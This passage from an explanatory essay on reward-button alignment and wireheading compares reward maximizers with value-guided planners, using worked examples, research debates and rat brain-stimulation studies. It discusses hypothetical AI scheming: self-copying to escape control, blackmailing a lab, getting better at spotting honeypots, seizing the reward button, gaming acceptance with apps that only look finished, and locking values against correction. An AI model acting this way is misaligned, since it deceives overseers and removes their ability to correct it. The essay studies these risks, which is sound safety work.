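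Byrnes argues that a few presses can be enough to make a machine seek more, because they have to teach it only that presses are good, just as one good meal is enough to bring the diner back to a restaurant. AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but Byrnes regards this as a limitation of AlphaZero and not of reinforcement learning in general. People didn't need millions of attempts to reach the moon. They expected something good to come of it, such as status or a secure job, and worked out how to get there. The argument is plausible for an agent that plans, but it rests on analogies with people.

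The engineer could then ask for ambitious work. In one of Byrnes's examples, the machine gets an account with $100,000 and a promise that its owner will press the button once the account yields $1 billion. The owner then waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for fraud. The machine already values the press and can plan for one years away, so the plan doesn't need credit assignment to attach value to the work, which would be hard after such a long delay. Byrnes concedes that a machine able to earn $1 billion on its own could probably subvert the arrangement too, in which case the owner should set it a smaller task.

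In comments on the essay, some readers treated wanting the button press as a kind of wireheading. Byrnes replied that it is no more wireheading than wanting to eat when hungry. Eating leads to reward in the brain, but a hungry person wants food. He thought the name "reward button" might have caused the confusion and "big red button" might have been clearer. He thinks a machine trained this way probably wouldn't want reward itself, though he doesn't rule it out.

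A little desire for reward need not change the outcome. Suppose the planner values each press at 1 and each unit of reward at w. Seizing the button brings 76 of each, and shorting the wire brings 89.1 units of reward alone. The wire is the better plan only if

89.1w > 76 + 76w

w > 5.8

The planner would have to value reward nearly six times as much as presses before it opened the wall. But if the hack gives ten times as much reward per step, the threshold falls to about 0.09, so a weak desire for reward is again enough.

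### Would the machine keep this goal?

One commenter doubted that a much smarter machine would still want the button pressed, because its goal might generalize strangely. It might seek the internal state that a press causes, or a more extreme state that no press could cause. Or it might try to reshape the world to fit ideas that happened to come up whenever someone pressed the button.

Byrnes's machine keeps learning, and he thought the commenter was picturing one that trains once and then stops. If his machine comes to want other red buttons pressed, it will press one expecting a reward and get none. With the update rule for a single reward and a step size of 0.3, the value of a look-alike button falls from 1 to about 0.17 after five unrewarded presses.

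This reply works for mistakes that the machine can repeat and survive, but not for a plan that it can carry out only once. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes points out that when a machine copies itself elsewhere or edits its own reward function, a later update comes too late. He answers the commenter partly by assuming that security measures block such plans. For the same reason, he can't predict what a machine that had escaped control would do. It might drug people until they wanted to press the button, let a robot press it, or build more buttons and wire them to itself.

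The same commenter noted that many addicts want to stop wanting the drug. A machine might likewise regard its craving as foreign to its other goals and remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because they have many other innate drives, which compete with the drug. He therefore recommends removing the machine's other drives first, so that nothing would compete with the button if it still appealed. He compares the result to clinical depression, in which music, popularity and curiosity all lose their appeal.

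The objection may rest on an intuition that people's real desires come from a different source than their urges. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) lists this among the human intuitions that make pessimistic arguments about AI seem alien. Another reader added that reward would make a learning machine more capable, whereas drugs make people weaker, so the machine would have less reason to restrain itself. These points weaken the comparison with a reluctant addict, but they don't show that an engineer could find and remove every competing drive in a machine that already understands the world.

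As the machine pursues presses, its value function might also come to favor the engineer's footsteps towards the button, useful knowledge, or resources. A reader asked whether the machine, on reflection, would value only the press or endorse some of these as well. If it played recordings of footsteps and no press followed, the footsteps would lose value. But knowledge and resources usually do help to get presses, so experience might never reduce their value. The reader also imagined a machine that values something else but earns presses as reliably as one that values them, to keep its values from changing until it can destroy the button.

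### A button the machine never sees

Engineers could instead hide the button. *Reward button alignment* describes a variant in which the machine sends an email and the engineers then pause it, read the email and score it. When they restart the machine, the score enters its learning algorithm directly as reward. The machine doesn't perceive the pause, and it sees no hand moving towards a button and no disapproving face, so the learning algorithm credits the reward to sending the email. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would simply feel satisfying, like swallowing food when hungry.

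The hope is that the machine would come to value the task itself. One reader linked this to Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which a trainer rewards an agent right after it puts away trash, and the agent comes to value putting away trash. If the agent later finds the reward button, it avoids pressing it because a press might change its values. The reader compared this agent to someone who writes books for pleasure, and the press-seeking machine to someone who writes only for money and would rather have the money without writing.

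Byrnes doesn't think he contradicts Turner. Turner argues that a machine won't inevitably want the button pressed, and Byrnes argues that designers who follow his instructions can make it want this. Byrnes also agrees that advanced machines of this kind would almost certainly prefer to keep their present values, even if changing them would bring more reward. In the worked case, a planner that valued finished apps would keep writing them, like the agent whose present reward function counts apps.

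Whether the task acquires the value may depend on how many different tasks the machine does. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely. With enough diversity, such reasoning dominates by the end of training even if it was very unlikely at the start. Diversity could matter here because a machine that gets reward for emails, apps and research has no single task to credit, but all these tasks please whoever is scoring. However, the toy model compares patterns of reasoning that training might select and doesn't simulate a planner with a learned value function.

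### Learning to seem successful

Byrnes thinks even the hidden button would fail. The engineers score what they can see, so they reward apparent success even when it differs from actual success. He expects the machine to value "seeming to complete the task" over completing it, and to dislike getting caught misbehaving more than the misbehavior itself.

Suppose the machine starts by valuing both "the app works" and "the app looks finished", and the engineer keeps accepting some broken apps along with the working ones. Only "the app looks finished" predicts every reward, so value gradually shifts to it from "the app works", just as accidental presses could shift value from apps to reward. Handing in broken apps was worth nothing to a planner that valued only working apps, but it is now worth 70, compared with 60 for honest work.

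In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes extends this argument to almost every reward function in the literature. He uses *scheming* to mean that a machine pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. Such a function can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) adds that algorithms built to find whatever action best serves an objective will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

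Byrnes's main example of scheming is a machine that secretly copies itself onto the internet, where the copy gathers money and power. This would help with almost any goal. The copy could buy computing power for a machine that wants to win video games, hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great paper, or blackmail the laboratory for one that wants reward. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms often miss the strategy that would bring the most reward.

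Engineers might respond by staging tempting opportunities to misbehave, known as *honeypots*, and penalizing the machine when it takes one. Byrnes recommends them as a check, but doesn't expect them to remove the desire to misbehave. A prisoner caught trying to escape a few times still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot opens the front door. Likewise, a machine that falls for a honeypot learns that this opportunity wasn't safe, but it still likes the idea of breaking rules without getting caught, so it has a reason to get better at spotting traps.

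Byrnes also doesn't expect an agent to favor "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just because the first is simpler. An agent keeps an exception if it helps to predict reward. For example, game-playing programs can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

In the comments, a critic objected that training rewards actions over a limited period. Secretly gathering power would gain value only if it led to reward within that period, so the critic thought Byrnes should claim only that scheming might happen. Byrnes answered that planners aren't limited in this way, citing his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. His answer is convincing for a machine that can value a distant outcome and plan towards it, but it applies much less to systems that learn mainly which immediate responses bring reward.

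The critic also argued that overseers need only be good enough that the machine can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the machine would want to do if it were certain of getting away with it. Similarly, a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to space. Adults can easily keep him out of a rocket, but they can hardly prevent every climb that might give him the idea. This defends the claim about the machine's desires but leaves open how often it would act on them. To act on them, it would have to predict which violations the overseers would miss.

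Another reader asked whether the same problem would affect a reward function that depends on the machine's internal states. If engineers rewarded an internal sign of sincerity, the machine could learn to fake the sign. Byrnes partly agreed. He already thinks that a curiosity reward, which also depends on internal states, is vulnerable to his argument. He has more hope for something like the human drive for approval, which can make people proud of being honest even when nobody is watching. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he went back and forth on whether such honesty depends on some chance of getting caught, which a machine far more capable than the people around it might not face.

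### Which safeguards still differ

Under either account, the agent may try to secure the button against people, because they could cut off a reward maximizer's reward or a press-seeking planner's presses. Byrnes expects the planner to want most or all humans dead if possible, or otherwise turned into something like willing button-pressers. Whether the agent wanted reward or presses makes little difference to people once it has taken control.

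Before then, the difference affects which safeguards work. The next table changes one or two features of the worked case at a time and shows what each agent chooses, with its expected reward or presses in brackets.

| Change to the case | Reward maximizer | Press-seeking planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Shorts the wire (89.1) | Seizes the button (76) |
| Chance of seizing the button falls to 0.6 | Shorts the wire (89.1) | Writes apps (60) |
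| Chance of shorting the wire falls to 0.5 | Seizes the button (76) | Seizes the button (76) |
| Both chances fall | Writes apps (60) | Writes apps (60) |
| Chance of shorting the wire falls to 0.5, and the wire goes dead if anyone takes the button | Writes apps (60) | Seizes the button (76) |
| Only the next 10 steps count | Shorts the wire (8.1) | Writes apps (6) |
| Honest work earns 90 presses | Writes apps (90) | Writes apps (90) |

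If only the wire is protected, both agents seize the button, so an engineer who saw this happen couldn't tell which kind of agent the machine was. A wire that goes dead when anyone takes the button deters only the reward maximizer. The planner would keep valuing presses until enough of them had failed to produce reward, and by then it would already control the button.

A short horizon discourages slow plans. Over ten steps, the planner would spend five seizing the button and expect only 0.8 × 5 = 4 presses, so it prefers to write apps, which earns 6. The reward maximizer still shorts the wire, because that takes only one step. One commenter on *Reward button alignment* suggested making AI systems seek reward within a single training episode, because they might then be less likely to scheme for long-term goals. This could help for a while, if nobody leaves a quick hack within reach. *Fitness-Seekers*,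 from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warns that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Designers who aim for a short-term reward seeker might get a machine with one of those motives instead.

A more elaborate safeguard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes. Bostrom imagined a machine that values secret number sequences, or *cryptographic reward tokens*. Its operators create the tokens in advance, hand them out steadily and can destroy them quickly if the machine tries to seize them. The first token provides 99% of the satisfaction the machine could ever get, the second provides 99% of the remainder, and so on. If cooperation keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1%, rebellion raises it to at least 2%, and losing one token means losing all later ones, then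 cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum. Rebelling is worth at most 0.98, so the machine cooperates.

Bostrom worried that the machine might not trust its operators to deliver the tokens, and a 3% chance that they would fail to do so could be enough to make a 2% risk look attractive. The scheme also assumes that the machine wants the tokens themselves. A reward maximizer would treat a token as a step toward its reward, and would skip that step if it could write to its own memory. Byrnes thinks training could make a brain-like machine want tokens much as it could make it want button presses, but he considers tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall.

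He also considers using the button for a limited time, to reward a machine for a plan to make later machines safe. The machine might produce a plan that convinces the engineer but doesn't work. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the same problem for any machine whose goal is to please people with its answer. A machine that wants them to be pleased in the short term will try to be convincing, whether or not it is right, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long term has a reason to take over and brainwash them. The engineer could have two copies of the machine debate the plan and reward the more persuasive one, but Byrnes expects both copies to cooperate to get control of the buttons.

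## Whether continued learning turns a value-guided planner into a reward seeker

The press-seeking planner does not short the wire because its value function gives no weight to reward without a press. But the planner keeps learning, and whenever a reward differs from its estimate, it moves the estimate closer to the reward it got. If this continued until the value function matched future reward for every possible plan, the planner would rank plans as a reward maximizer does, and it would short the wire. If learning stops before then, the planner may go on preferring presses or apps for as long as it runs. So the two accounts of wireheading may describe two kinds of agent or the same agent early and late in its training.

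### What the convergence proofs assume

Mathematicians have proved that some value-learning methods eventually reach the correct estimates. The best-known proof covers Q-learning in an environment whose rules don't change. It assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation and never stops trying any of them. It also assumes that the step sizes α₁, α₂, … for each estimate shrink at a suitable rate:

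Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The condition on αₙ lets learning overcome any starting error, and the condition on αₙ² makes random variation in the rewards average out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both. With a fixed step size of 0.3, estimates of random rewards keep fluctuating.

No real-world agent could keep a separate estimate for every situation, so practical learners use neural networks, which use the same adjustable numbers for many situations. A network may settle on the closest fit it can represent, and that fit can still be badly wrong about particular plans. Some combinations of network and update rule never settle on stable estimates.

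Tampering breaks the assumption that the agent tries everything. If the machine keeps its estimates in a table and has never shorted its wire, it can write apps for a million steps and its estimate for shorting the wire will stay exactly where it started. (A network might shift that estimate by generalizing from something similar.)

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner considers value iteration, a method that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. Suppose taking cocaine on the other side of the world has a value of 100, and each step of delay reduces that value by a tenth. The value is then 90 one step away, 81 two steps away, and about 35 ten steps away. An agent ten steps away sets off to take cocaine unless something closer is worth more than 35. Turner objects that real learning doesn't force an agent to do this. An AI that tried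 every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so a sensible one won't explore that way, and he concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply "even a little".

That is right for an agent that learns only from what happens to it. Value iteration, however, uses a model to calculate the value of going to the other side of the world without visiting it. A learner like Dyna can satisfy the condition in simulation, without ever touching the wire, so Turner's protection depends on how the agent trains its value function.

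An agent that learns from real experience tends to correct estimates that are too high, because it acts on them and gets less reward than it predicted, but estimates that are too low can last because the agent has no reason to test them. A good planner that follows its own estimates and gives an untried hack a value of 0 will therefore never discover that the value is too low.

Random exploration might lead the machine to a reward hack. Suppose it acts at random on 1% of its steps, choosing among ten actions. It will randomly take any particular action about once in 1,000 steps, so it will soon find a hack that takes one step. A hack that takes five particular steps in a row, with no reward for partial progress, has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵ on each attempt. Accidental discovery is therefore a serious risk mainly when the reward channel is exposed enough to hack in very few steps. A curiosity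 drive raises the risk because it makes untried actions attractive in themselves.

### Two accidental rewards

Suppose the wire behind the wall is loose, and brushing against it delivers a reward of 10. The machine initially assigns touching the wire a value of 0 and learns with a step size of 0.3. It also has another goal, whose value stays at 5. After one accidental touch, the estimate for the wire rises to 3, so the machine still prefers the other goal. After a second, the estimate is 5.1, so the machine starts touching the wire on purpose. The next touch raises the estimate to 6.57, and further touches move it towards 10.

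After n experiences of a reward r, starting from 0, the estimate is

V = r(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

The number of accidents that it takes to overtake the rival depends heavily on r and α:

| Reward from the wire | Step size | Accidents before the wire beats a rival worth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Never |

At a step size of 0.3, one accident is enough to change the machine's behavior if the wire gives a reward above about 16.7. A hacked signal can be far larger than any reward an engineer would give, so a single accident seems the more realistic worry. In the original example, though, if the engineer repairs the wire after the first accident, the estimate stays at 3 and the machine carries on as before.

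The calculation assumes that credit assignment attaches the reward to the idea of touching the wire. If the machine was thinking about something else, that thought might get the credit instead. Metoyer cites earlier work that derives conditions under which Q-learning agents in the game Snake develop "addictive" policies towards a drug-like reward. Researchers can therefore study this kind of shift towards reward seeking in programs as well as in theory.

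To prevent early accidents, Turner would keep the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of the crib until a child can understand addiction. Byrnes also accepts that an agent that has tried wireheading will want to do it again, so he too thinks the protection depends on the agent never having tried it.

### Training with reward and aiming at reward

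Turner's note of September 2023 restricts his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, and the update rule for the simplest of them, REINFORCE, shows why he thinks reward need not become a goal:

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The reward r only multiplies this gradient, which sets how far to move in that direction. The network need not receive r as an input or represent it.

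Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. He also asks why an agent that puts away trash in a blue room would come to aim at reward, when nobody expects it to aim at blue walls.

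Blue walls would no longer be a good comparison if the agent worked in many rooms, because the walls would change color while reward still followed every success. Turner partly allows for this, writing that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward across many tasks, since solving mazes and writing sonnets have little else in common. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that such an agent, if it understood its own hardware, might notice that a memory location received a high value each time it succeeded. The agent could notice this without wanting it, as Byrnes's example of cocaine shows. But if credit assignment reinforces thoughts about whatever predicts success across all tasks, thoughts about the memory location are a strong candidate for reinforcement.

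Turner's argument about selection also fails wherever reward and the intended task differ during training. Suppose that no working app is possible in 1% of training episodes, and that the engineer accepts a broken one in those episodes. A machine that aims at reward can then earn it in every episode, while one that aims at working apps can earn it in at most 99% of them. Repeated updates can amplify this small difference.

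Even so, *Physics of RL* notes that an agent could in principle train forever without seeking reward, by memorizing a good action for every training situation. In the essay's model of a single environment, reasoning about reward prevails over direct habits if it starts out more successful or improves quickly enough to catch up. The model assumes, unrealistically in its author's view, that getting better at the task directly doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward.

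There is some evidence from real systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 language model, taken before any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders rewarded a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, preferred the alternative, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference between the copies' coding styles measured how far the model followed the grader. That difference tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, while sensitivity to the other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

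This is evidence against the idea that policies trained with reward stay indifferent to it, and developers generally train language models with the kind of methods Turner had in mind. But these models' pretraining had already included a great deal of text about graders and rewards, and Turner says he hadn't analyzed the effects of such pretraining. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end or as a means to something else, which a model can do without aiming to alter its own reward signal.

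Turner expects generally intelligent learners to care about reward to some degree, through weaker, secondary values that form after they have come to value things like putting away trash. A footnote to his essay suggests that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. By his own test, that choice would make them reward optimizers with respect to pizza. Byrnes has said that he would claim only that such an agent need not pursue reward. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that it never will.

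### When the planner adds up predicted reward

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a wide range of learning agents, above all those that plan. Much of their disagreement comes down to how an agent scores a plan. Suppose it looks d steps ahead and reaches a state s:

score = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_d + V(s)

Each r̂ is a reward the world-model predicts within the d planned steps, and V(s) is the learned estimate for everything after them. At d = 0, the agent relies only on V and is Byrnes's value-guided planner. If d covers the agent's whole lifetime, V no longer matters and the agent is a reward maximizer. Practical planners often lie in between, such as those in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), which combine predicted rewards with a final value estimate.

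A single step of lookahead can be enough to make the machine choose a hack it has never tried. Suppose the machine has never touched the loose wire, so V is 0, but its world-model correctly predicts a reward of 10. With no lookahead (d = 0), the machine compares 0 with its rival goal's value of 5 and ignores the wire. With one step (d = 1), the wire scores 10 + 0, so the machine reaches for it.

Gwern's main example was AlphaZero, which plays Go by searching through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate positions when it has no time to search further. Gwern regards the network as a cache for the search. A longer search replaces more of the network's guesses with the results of finished games, which corrects the network's estimates if they overvalue, say, capturing stones. He noted that such programs will sacrifice territory when they are ahead to make winning more certain,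 because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

Turner replied that AlphaZero as a whole doesn't optimize for reward, because it depends so heavily on a learned evaluator that may track something that correlated with reward in the past. But he conceded that a system does optimize reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI. He also said that the essay had analyzed only the model-free case, but that he meant its lesson to apply more broadly.

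They therefore agree about the extremes. For AlphaZero, Gwern seems closer to right, since a program that gives up pieces for a safer win isn't behaving as if it valued pieces. Planning in the open world is harder because nobody can search to the end of a five-year project, so more of the decision depends on V.

AlphaZero is also a poor example of an agent that would wirehead. Its search applies the rules of Go in a simulation that doesn't include the computer it runs on or the memory location that stores the score, so the only way to get more reward there is to win. In this it resembles an agent that judges futures by its present reward function. To tamper with its reward, a planner needs a world-model that includes its own hardware and an r̂ that predicts the reward signal it will receive.

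### A learner inside the learner

Gwern also argued that Turner's claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a simple training method can produce an agent that learns and plans in a more sophisticated way. Researchers call this *meta-learning*.

His illustration has two levers, of which only the left one usually gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one out of habit. A recurrent network can carry information from one step to the next. If its inputs include its recent rewards and its training included many swaps, it changes levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights haven't changed since training ended.

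The recurrent network has learned to do something like statistical inference. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network starts with a probability of 1 in 500 that the levers have just swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, because failure has a probability of 0.8 after a swap and 0.2 otherwise. After four failures the odds are still about 2 to 1 against a swap. After five they are about 2 to 1 in favor, and switching levers is the better choice.

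This shows that a method with no explicit goal can train a network that chooses whatever is currently rewarded. It also weakens Turner's use of evolution. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people who can set out to win a game of Go, so we can infer little about a system's goals from the lack of goals in the method that produced it. However, the recurrent network uses reward as evidence about which lever is better, and it has not been given a way to write its own reward input. Whether it would use one depends on how its habit of following reward generalizes, so the original question about wireheading remains open.

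The reverse also happens. An agent that uses a lot of computation to plan may turn its conclusions into habits that need much less, and a habit can persist after it has stopped producing reward.

### Search that finds the planner's own mistakes

A planner can choose a bad plan even if it doesn't seek reward. It picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan may score high because it is good or because the value function overrates it. The more plans the planner considers, the more chances it has to find one that the value function greatly overrates.

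Suppose that every available plan is worth the same, and that the machine's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the machine overrates the best-looking of 10 plans by about 1.5, the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. In this extreme case, extra search only finds larger errors. If some plans are better than others, search finds those too, and the question is which effect is larger.

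*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable (2026)* describes this kind of exploitation as a value inversion, in which a model ranks options in the wrong order. The paper stresses that learned models are least certain where data is scarce, and that an agent planning inside such a model cannot correct it by trial and error. The model is likely to be uncertain about tampering, since designers try hard to keep examples of it out of the training data.

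*CriticJEPA* (2026) tested the effect in a simulated maze. The planner started with random candidate plans and refined them in up to 90 steps, using a fixed world-model to predict how close each plan would bring it to its goal. The paper compared predicted and actual results for plans carried out from 720 saved situations. Extra optimization improved the predicted score much more than the actual result. Each adjustment can improve the plan, inflate its predicted score, or do both, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

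Stronger search doesn't always make this worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* compared planners in a simulated navigation task and found that predicted return exceeded actual return by about 2 units for all of them. With a planning horizon of 10, the excess ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. Much of it is explained by the value function's training, which biases its estimates upward. The paper found no evidence that its gradient-based method exploited the model more than random sampling did. The two studies are compatible, since this one mostly compared kinds of planner, while the other varied the amount of optimization.

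More experience can reduce a planner's exploitation of errors in its world-model, but may not stop it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner trained through a fixed world-model can exploit the model's errors, and that fine-tuning with Dyna reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. Each correction removes an error that the planner has found, but the next search may find another.

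This gives the engineer's machine a path to tampering that requires no desire for reward. Suppose its value function assigns high value to finished apps but greatly overrates some strange rearrangement of its own files. The machine tries the rearrangement for the sake of the apps, and this happens to set its reward to the maximum. It now has the experience that the convergence argument requires, and its value estimate for the hack starts to rise. Stronger planning can therefore undermine the protection that comes from never having tried the hack.

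### An agent that foresees the update

People can refuse an experience because they expect to like it. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) he calls the general strategy *deliberate incomplete exploration*.

Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and can spend each one on apps worth 5. The loose wire is in its path, and the machine expects to brush against it on each of the next two steps. A detour would take four steps. If the machine predicts how the two accidents would change its values, it expects to spend the remaining 98 steps touching the wire, which is worth nothing by its present standards. The detour leaves 96 steps for apps, worth 480 in total, so it takes the detour. A machine that doesn't foresee the change expects 98 × 5 = 490 from going straight ahead, so it does that and comes to value touching the wire.

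An agent that can edit its own code has more direct options. Byrnes suggests it might lower its learning rate, build a successor that learns differently, or add a way to inspect and undo each update. Turner expects most agents to avoid wireheading for the same reason his trash-collecting agent avoids the reward button.

A machine can use the same foresight to protect bad values from correction. If it wants to deceive the engineer, it has as much reason to avoid learning honesty as to avoid learning to value wireheading. A footnote in Turner's essay credits Quintin Pope with the remark that an AI might seize the reward button just to stop people from using it to change its values. An agent can therefore take control of its reward channel without wanting reward.

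The best way for an agent to protect its values depends on how it learns. If each reward immediately makes the rewarded activity more attractive, the agent should avoid being rewarded for anything it doesn't already value. But if training changes whichever behavior scores badly, the agent may protect its values better by doing what the engineers reward, in which case the engineers will see nothing wrong.

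Byrnes thinks designers should by default expect an agent to resist changes to its desires, though he doesn't consider this resistance inevitable. A man in the middle of a long disarmament campaign, for example, will refuse a meditation course that would make him content with the world as it is. Yet people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older, and describe the changes as growing wiser. An agent may have some desires about the distant future and others that make it open to change.

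A weak desire for reward creates the opposite risk. The agent's other desires usually outweigh it, but if the agent can permanently rewrite itself into a wireheader, the desire for reward needs to outweigh them only once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each day, perhaps because the agent has run out of interesting apps. Over three years, the chance that the agent rewrites itself is about two in three, since the chance that it never does is 0.999^1,095, or about 0.33. The agent could later reverse an ordinary change of mind, but after this one it would have no desire to change back.

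A machine that foresaw that continued learning would turn it into a reward seeker could lock its present values first. That would protect those values from wireheading, but it would also prevent its engineer from correcting them.

### Too much learning or too little

Byrnes presents the choice as a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A brain-like agent learns facts without changing its desires, and it learns new desires from rewarding experiences. The more it learns from reward, the more closely its desires match the reward function, including the parts its designers got wrong. Enough of this learning leads to specification gaming, of which Byrnes treats wireheading as a special case.

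Designers might therefore let the agent keep learning facts but stop it from learning desires. Byrnes thinks the agent could remain very capable, since foresight and planning can do much of what trained habits would otherwise do. But he rejects simply setting the learning rate for desires to zero after a fixed time. That would work if the agent learned the intended goal before the loopholes. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the agent, so there might be no good time to stop.

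A more selective method may do better. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, giving it a very high value and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. He argues that this agent wouldn't trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Likewise, someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain will blow it up wouldn't save it by coming to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A commenter observed that humans deceive themselves like this all the time. The engineers could also pick the wrong concept, such as a person saying the words "human flourishing".

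Byrnes suspects that human compassion relies on selective learning too. He hypothesizes that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which it updates only when it senses a real person nearby. The detector still responds to thoughts of absent people, but those thoughts don't retrain it. Somebody who gets away with cheating a distant friend therefore doesn't gradually learn to stop caring. One reader objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves without much compassion for them, and that culture and reasoning have shaped morality as much as any innate mechanism. If so, copying the mechanism into a machine would give it only part of the morality people hope for.

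Stopping early also has drawbacks. The agent keeps whatever desires it had at the time, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random number at the start of training. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with *concept extrapolation*. A concept like "flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that will shift as the agent learns more. When those associations conflict, as they might over whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, a person can keep consulting their moral reactions. An agent whose desires no longer change in response to such reactions might settle the matter almost at random, or stop caring about the concept.

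The same reader replied that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this objection. He points out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may be familiar to a model trained on that text. But he expects a powerful agent's future to contain things that would be unfamiliar even to such a model.

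A commenter on the essay pointed out that an agent can have the problems of too much learning and too little at the same time, so a setting between the two may not avoid both. After a thousand rewards, the engineer's machine may have learned exactly which broken apps he will accept, while its value estimate for copying itself onto another computer is still based on no experience.

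## What drug use and brain stimulation show about the brain

Some drugs act directly on the brain's reward system, and since the 1950s experimenters have also been able to stimulate it with electrodes. The behavior of animals and people with these shortcuts to reward offers some evidence about which account of wireheading describes them better.

The accounts differ most clearly over someone who has heard of a drug or an electrode but never tried it. A reward maximizer with a good world-model should want it as soon as it understands the effect, and should give up whatever brings less reward in total. A value-guided planner should want it only after trying it, unless it already values something it connects with the drug, such as feeling good. Its older desires should also keep competing with the drug.

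After the first dose, an ideal reward maximizer is harder to distinguish from an agent with a learned value function. An animal that returns for more of a large reward may be forecasting the reward, or it may be following a value estimate that the first dose raised. Experiments on rats can show whether they still want other things after stimulation. They can hardly show whether a rat would want a reward it knew about but had never experienced, because researchers can't describe the reward to it.

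An artificial agent's reward signal can be a number on a wire, but it is also unclear what the reward signal in a brain is. It might be pleasure, the output of innate circuits, or the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons. One of these can change without the others, so the claim that an animal maximizes reward can be tested only by measuring the reward separately from the animal's choices.

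### Rats and people with electrodes

In experiments that followed his and Milner's discovery, Olds found that a rat with a well-placed electrode began to search its box eagerly after a single pulse. After stepping on the pedal two or three times, it settled into pressing once or twice a second. Some of his rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. The speed of learning supports Byrnes's claim that a few rewards can be enough to make a learner seek more.

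In some brain areas, electrical stimulation seems to act on a particular drive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when stimulated also pressed a lever at a high rate for stimulation. Going without food often made the rats press much more.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) studied how hungry rats worked for food when they could also get brain stimulation, in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. According to later accounts, the rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day, and some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that hour pressing the lever for stimulation that they would have starved.

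Rats that starve while pressing a lever for brain stimulation do not behave much like far-sighted reward maximizers, though they are often cited as the clearest case of wireheading in an animal. A rat that understood its situation and cared about future stimulation would eat enough to stay alive and keep pressing. The starving rats look more like learners with a very high value estimate for pressing the lever, or like maximizers that consider only the next few minutes.

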